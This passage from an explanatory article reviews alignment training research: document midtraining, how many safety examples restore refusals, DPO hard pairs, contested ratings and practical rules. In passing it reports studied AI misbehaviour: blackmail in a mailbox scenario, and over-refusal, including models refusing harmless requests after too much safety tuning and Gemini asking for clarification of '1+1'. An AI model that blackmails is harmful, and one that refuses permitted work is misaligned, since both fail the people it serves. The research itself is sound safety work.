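OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, casts more doubt on documents as a remedy. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar in size to o4-mini, a small reasoning model, on 230,000 documents about AIs that make the aligned choice. They trained a second copy on as many documents about AIs that misbehave, and a third on neither set. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but gave them no safety training.

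On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the copies ranked as expected, with the one trained on documents about good AIs first and the one trained on documents about bad AIs last. On most of the chat tests, these two copies behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the third. In agentic tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. One possible explanation is that documents about either kind of AI make a model reason more about alignment.

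This conflicts with Anthropic's results less than it seems to. OpenAI's documents told stories about AIs in general, while Anthropic's also explained the principles that Claude itself should follow. OpenAI also left out the aligned conversations that Li and colleagues needed for their low rates. In Anthropic's tests on a smaller Claude model, the benefit of documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training included tasks about avoiding harm. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), the advantage of document training disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. Documents therefore seem to work best when later training reinforces the same values, and poorly as a substitute for that training.

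### How many safety examples a model needs

Restoring or preserving a model's refusals can take very few examples. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, report that a single safety example fully restored the safeguards that five models had lost in fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with ten examples. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) protected a model during fine-tuning with 20, and *SafeSteer* (2026) needed 100. These methods start from models that can already refuse, and *SafeSteer* explicitly depends on this ability.

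Fine-tuning on more safety examples makes a model less harmful, up to a point. The table gives harmfulness scores from *SafeMERGE* (2025) for four chat models fine-tuned on different numbers of safety examples. Lower scores are better.

| Safety examples | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.0 | 8.9 | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 500 | 1.8 | 7.1 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
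| 1,000 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| 2,500 | 1.5 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 8.7 |

The scores stop improving after 500 to 1,000 examples, and the Qwen models' scores get worse. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that too many safety examples can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

This doesn't mean that a thousand examples can align a model. Refusing an openly harmful request is a narrow skill that chat models already have. Deciding what to do with compromising information in a mailbox takes much broader judgment, and Kutasov and colleagues still saw improvement on that task at 350 million tokens of documents.

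### Hard preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers with the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \beta \left[ \log \frac{p(y_w)}{p_{ref}(y_w)} - \log \frac{p(y_l)}{p_{ref}(y_l)} \right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The probability the model assigns to an answer is $p$, and $p_{ref}$ is the probability it assigned before this training. The constant $\beta$ sets the scale, and $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/(1 + e^{-\Delta})$. The gap $\Delta$ is large when the model has learned to favour the preferred answer.

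A pair's influence on the model is proportional to $\sigma(-\Delta)$, which is 0.05 for a gap of 3, 0.5 for a gap of 0 and 0.95 for a gap of −3. Hard pairs, whose responses the model can't tell apart or ranks the wrong way round, therefore have the most influence. This is useful if the labelled ranking reflects a real difference in quality, and harmful otherwise.

Researchers disagree about which case is more common. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) dropped the pairs with the highest loss and raised win rates on a test of general chat replies by 9 to 16%. Swapping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs didn't help, so mislabelling was not the main problem. Larger models could use more of the hard pairs. The best share to keep was 64% for a model with 3 billion weights and 81% for one with 14 billion.

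Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, kept only the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps, and this beat training on the full data in more than two thirds of cases. The loss rises as the gap falls, so they and Gao and colleagues ranked pairs by essentially the same quantity but recommend opposite ends of the ranking. Gao and colleagues trained models on half of the data to score the other half, while Qi and colleagues used a separate model that was already aligned. Nobody has shown that this difference explains the conflict.

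Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, suggest keeping the hard pairs but using only their preferred answers, for ordinary fine-tuning instead of DPO. They called a pair hard if its two answers had similar quality ratings. DPO gave worse results on these pairs than on easy ones, but fine-tuning made them useful. This is a sensible compromise, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, since Qi and colleagues got good results from hard pairs with DPO. These experiments also mostly concern the general quality of replies, and the results may differ for safety.

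Pairs of preferred and rejected answers can be too easy to tell apart to teach a model safety. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models with 7 or 8 billion weights on pairs of answers to 10,000 safety prompts. When GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, but the attack success rate stayed high. The model could tell such answers apart by their safety or by GPT-4o's style, and the style is easier to learn. The models were safest when they wrote both answers and a separate scoring model ranked them. The source of the answers made almost no difference on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

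### Contested ratings

People often disagree about which answer is better. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers about gender for toxicity and four other qualities. Raters disagreed in about 85% of cases. Training on every individual rating reduced the models' toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority view, and training only on unanimous ratings did worst.

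Contested examples evidently contain useful information, but the methods compared also used different amounts of data. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 answers, so taking a majority vote leaves at most a third as many training examples as using every rating, and requiring unanimity leaves far fewer. A fair test would give each method the same number of examples.

### Practical rules

The evidence supports several rules for developers, some more firmly than others.

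- **Include the reasons for good behaviour.** Training on explained refusals left a misalignment rate of 3%, against 15% for refusals chosen only for their outcome.
- **Spend most on rewriting responses.** Omitting this step ruined the difficult advice set. Google DeepMind's team recommends saving the most expensive model for it if money is short.
- **Keep some tests far from the training data.** Sonnet 4.5's low blackmail rate did not carry over to unfamiliar situations.
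- **Check the whole set for repeated patterns.** Google DeepMind's team trained Gemini on examples of asking for clarification, each reasonable by itself, and the model then asked for clarification even of "What is 1+1?". The team now has a language model list the patterns that recur in batches of examples and count them across the set.
- **Demonstrate every important rule.** In the charter experiment, models followed rules they had only read about much less reliably than rules they had seen in fine-tuning.
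- **Look for the few examples that contradict the intended principle.** In the same experiment, 164 of them reversed the model's behaviour.
- **Mix in ordinary training data.** Google DeepMind's team found that this helped to preserve a model's abilities, while fine-tuning on alignment data alone was more likely to cause strange behaviour.
- **Add safety examples in stages, and test harmless requests each time.** In *SafeMERGE*, the Qwen models did better with 500 examples than with 2,500.
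- **Take both answers in a safety pair from the model being trained.** The evidence for this comes only from small models trained with DPO.
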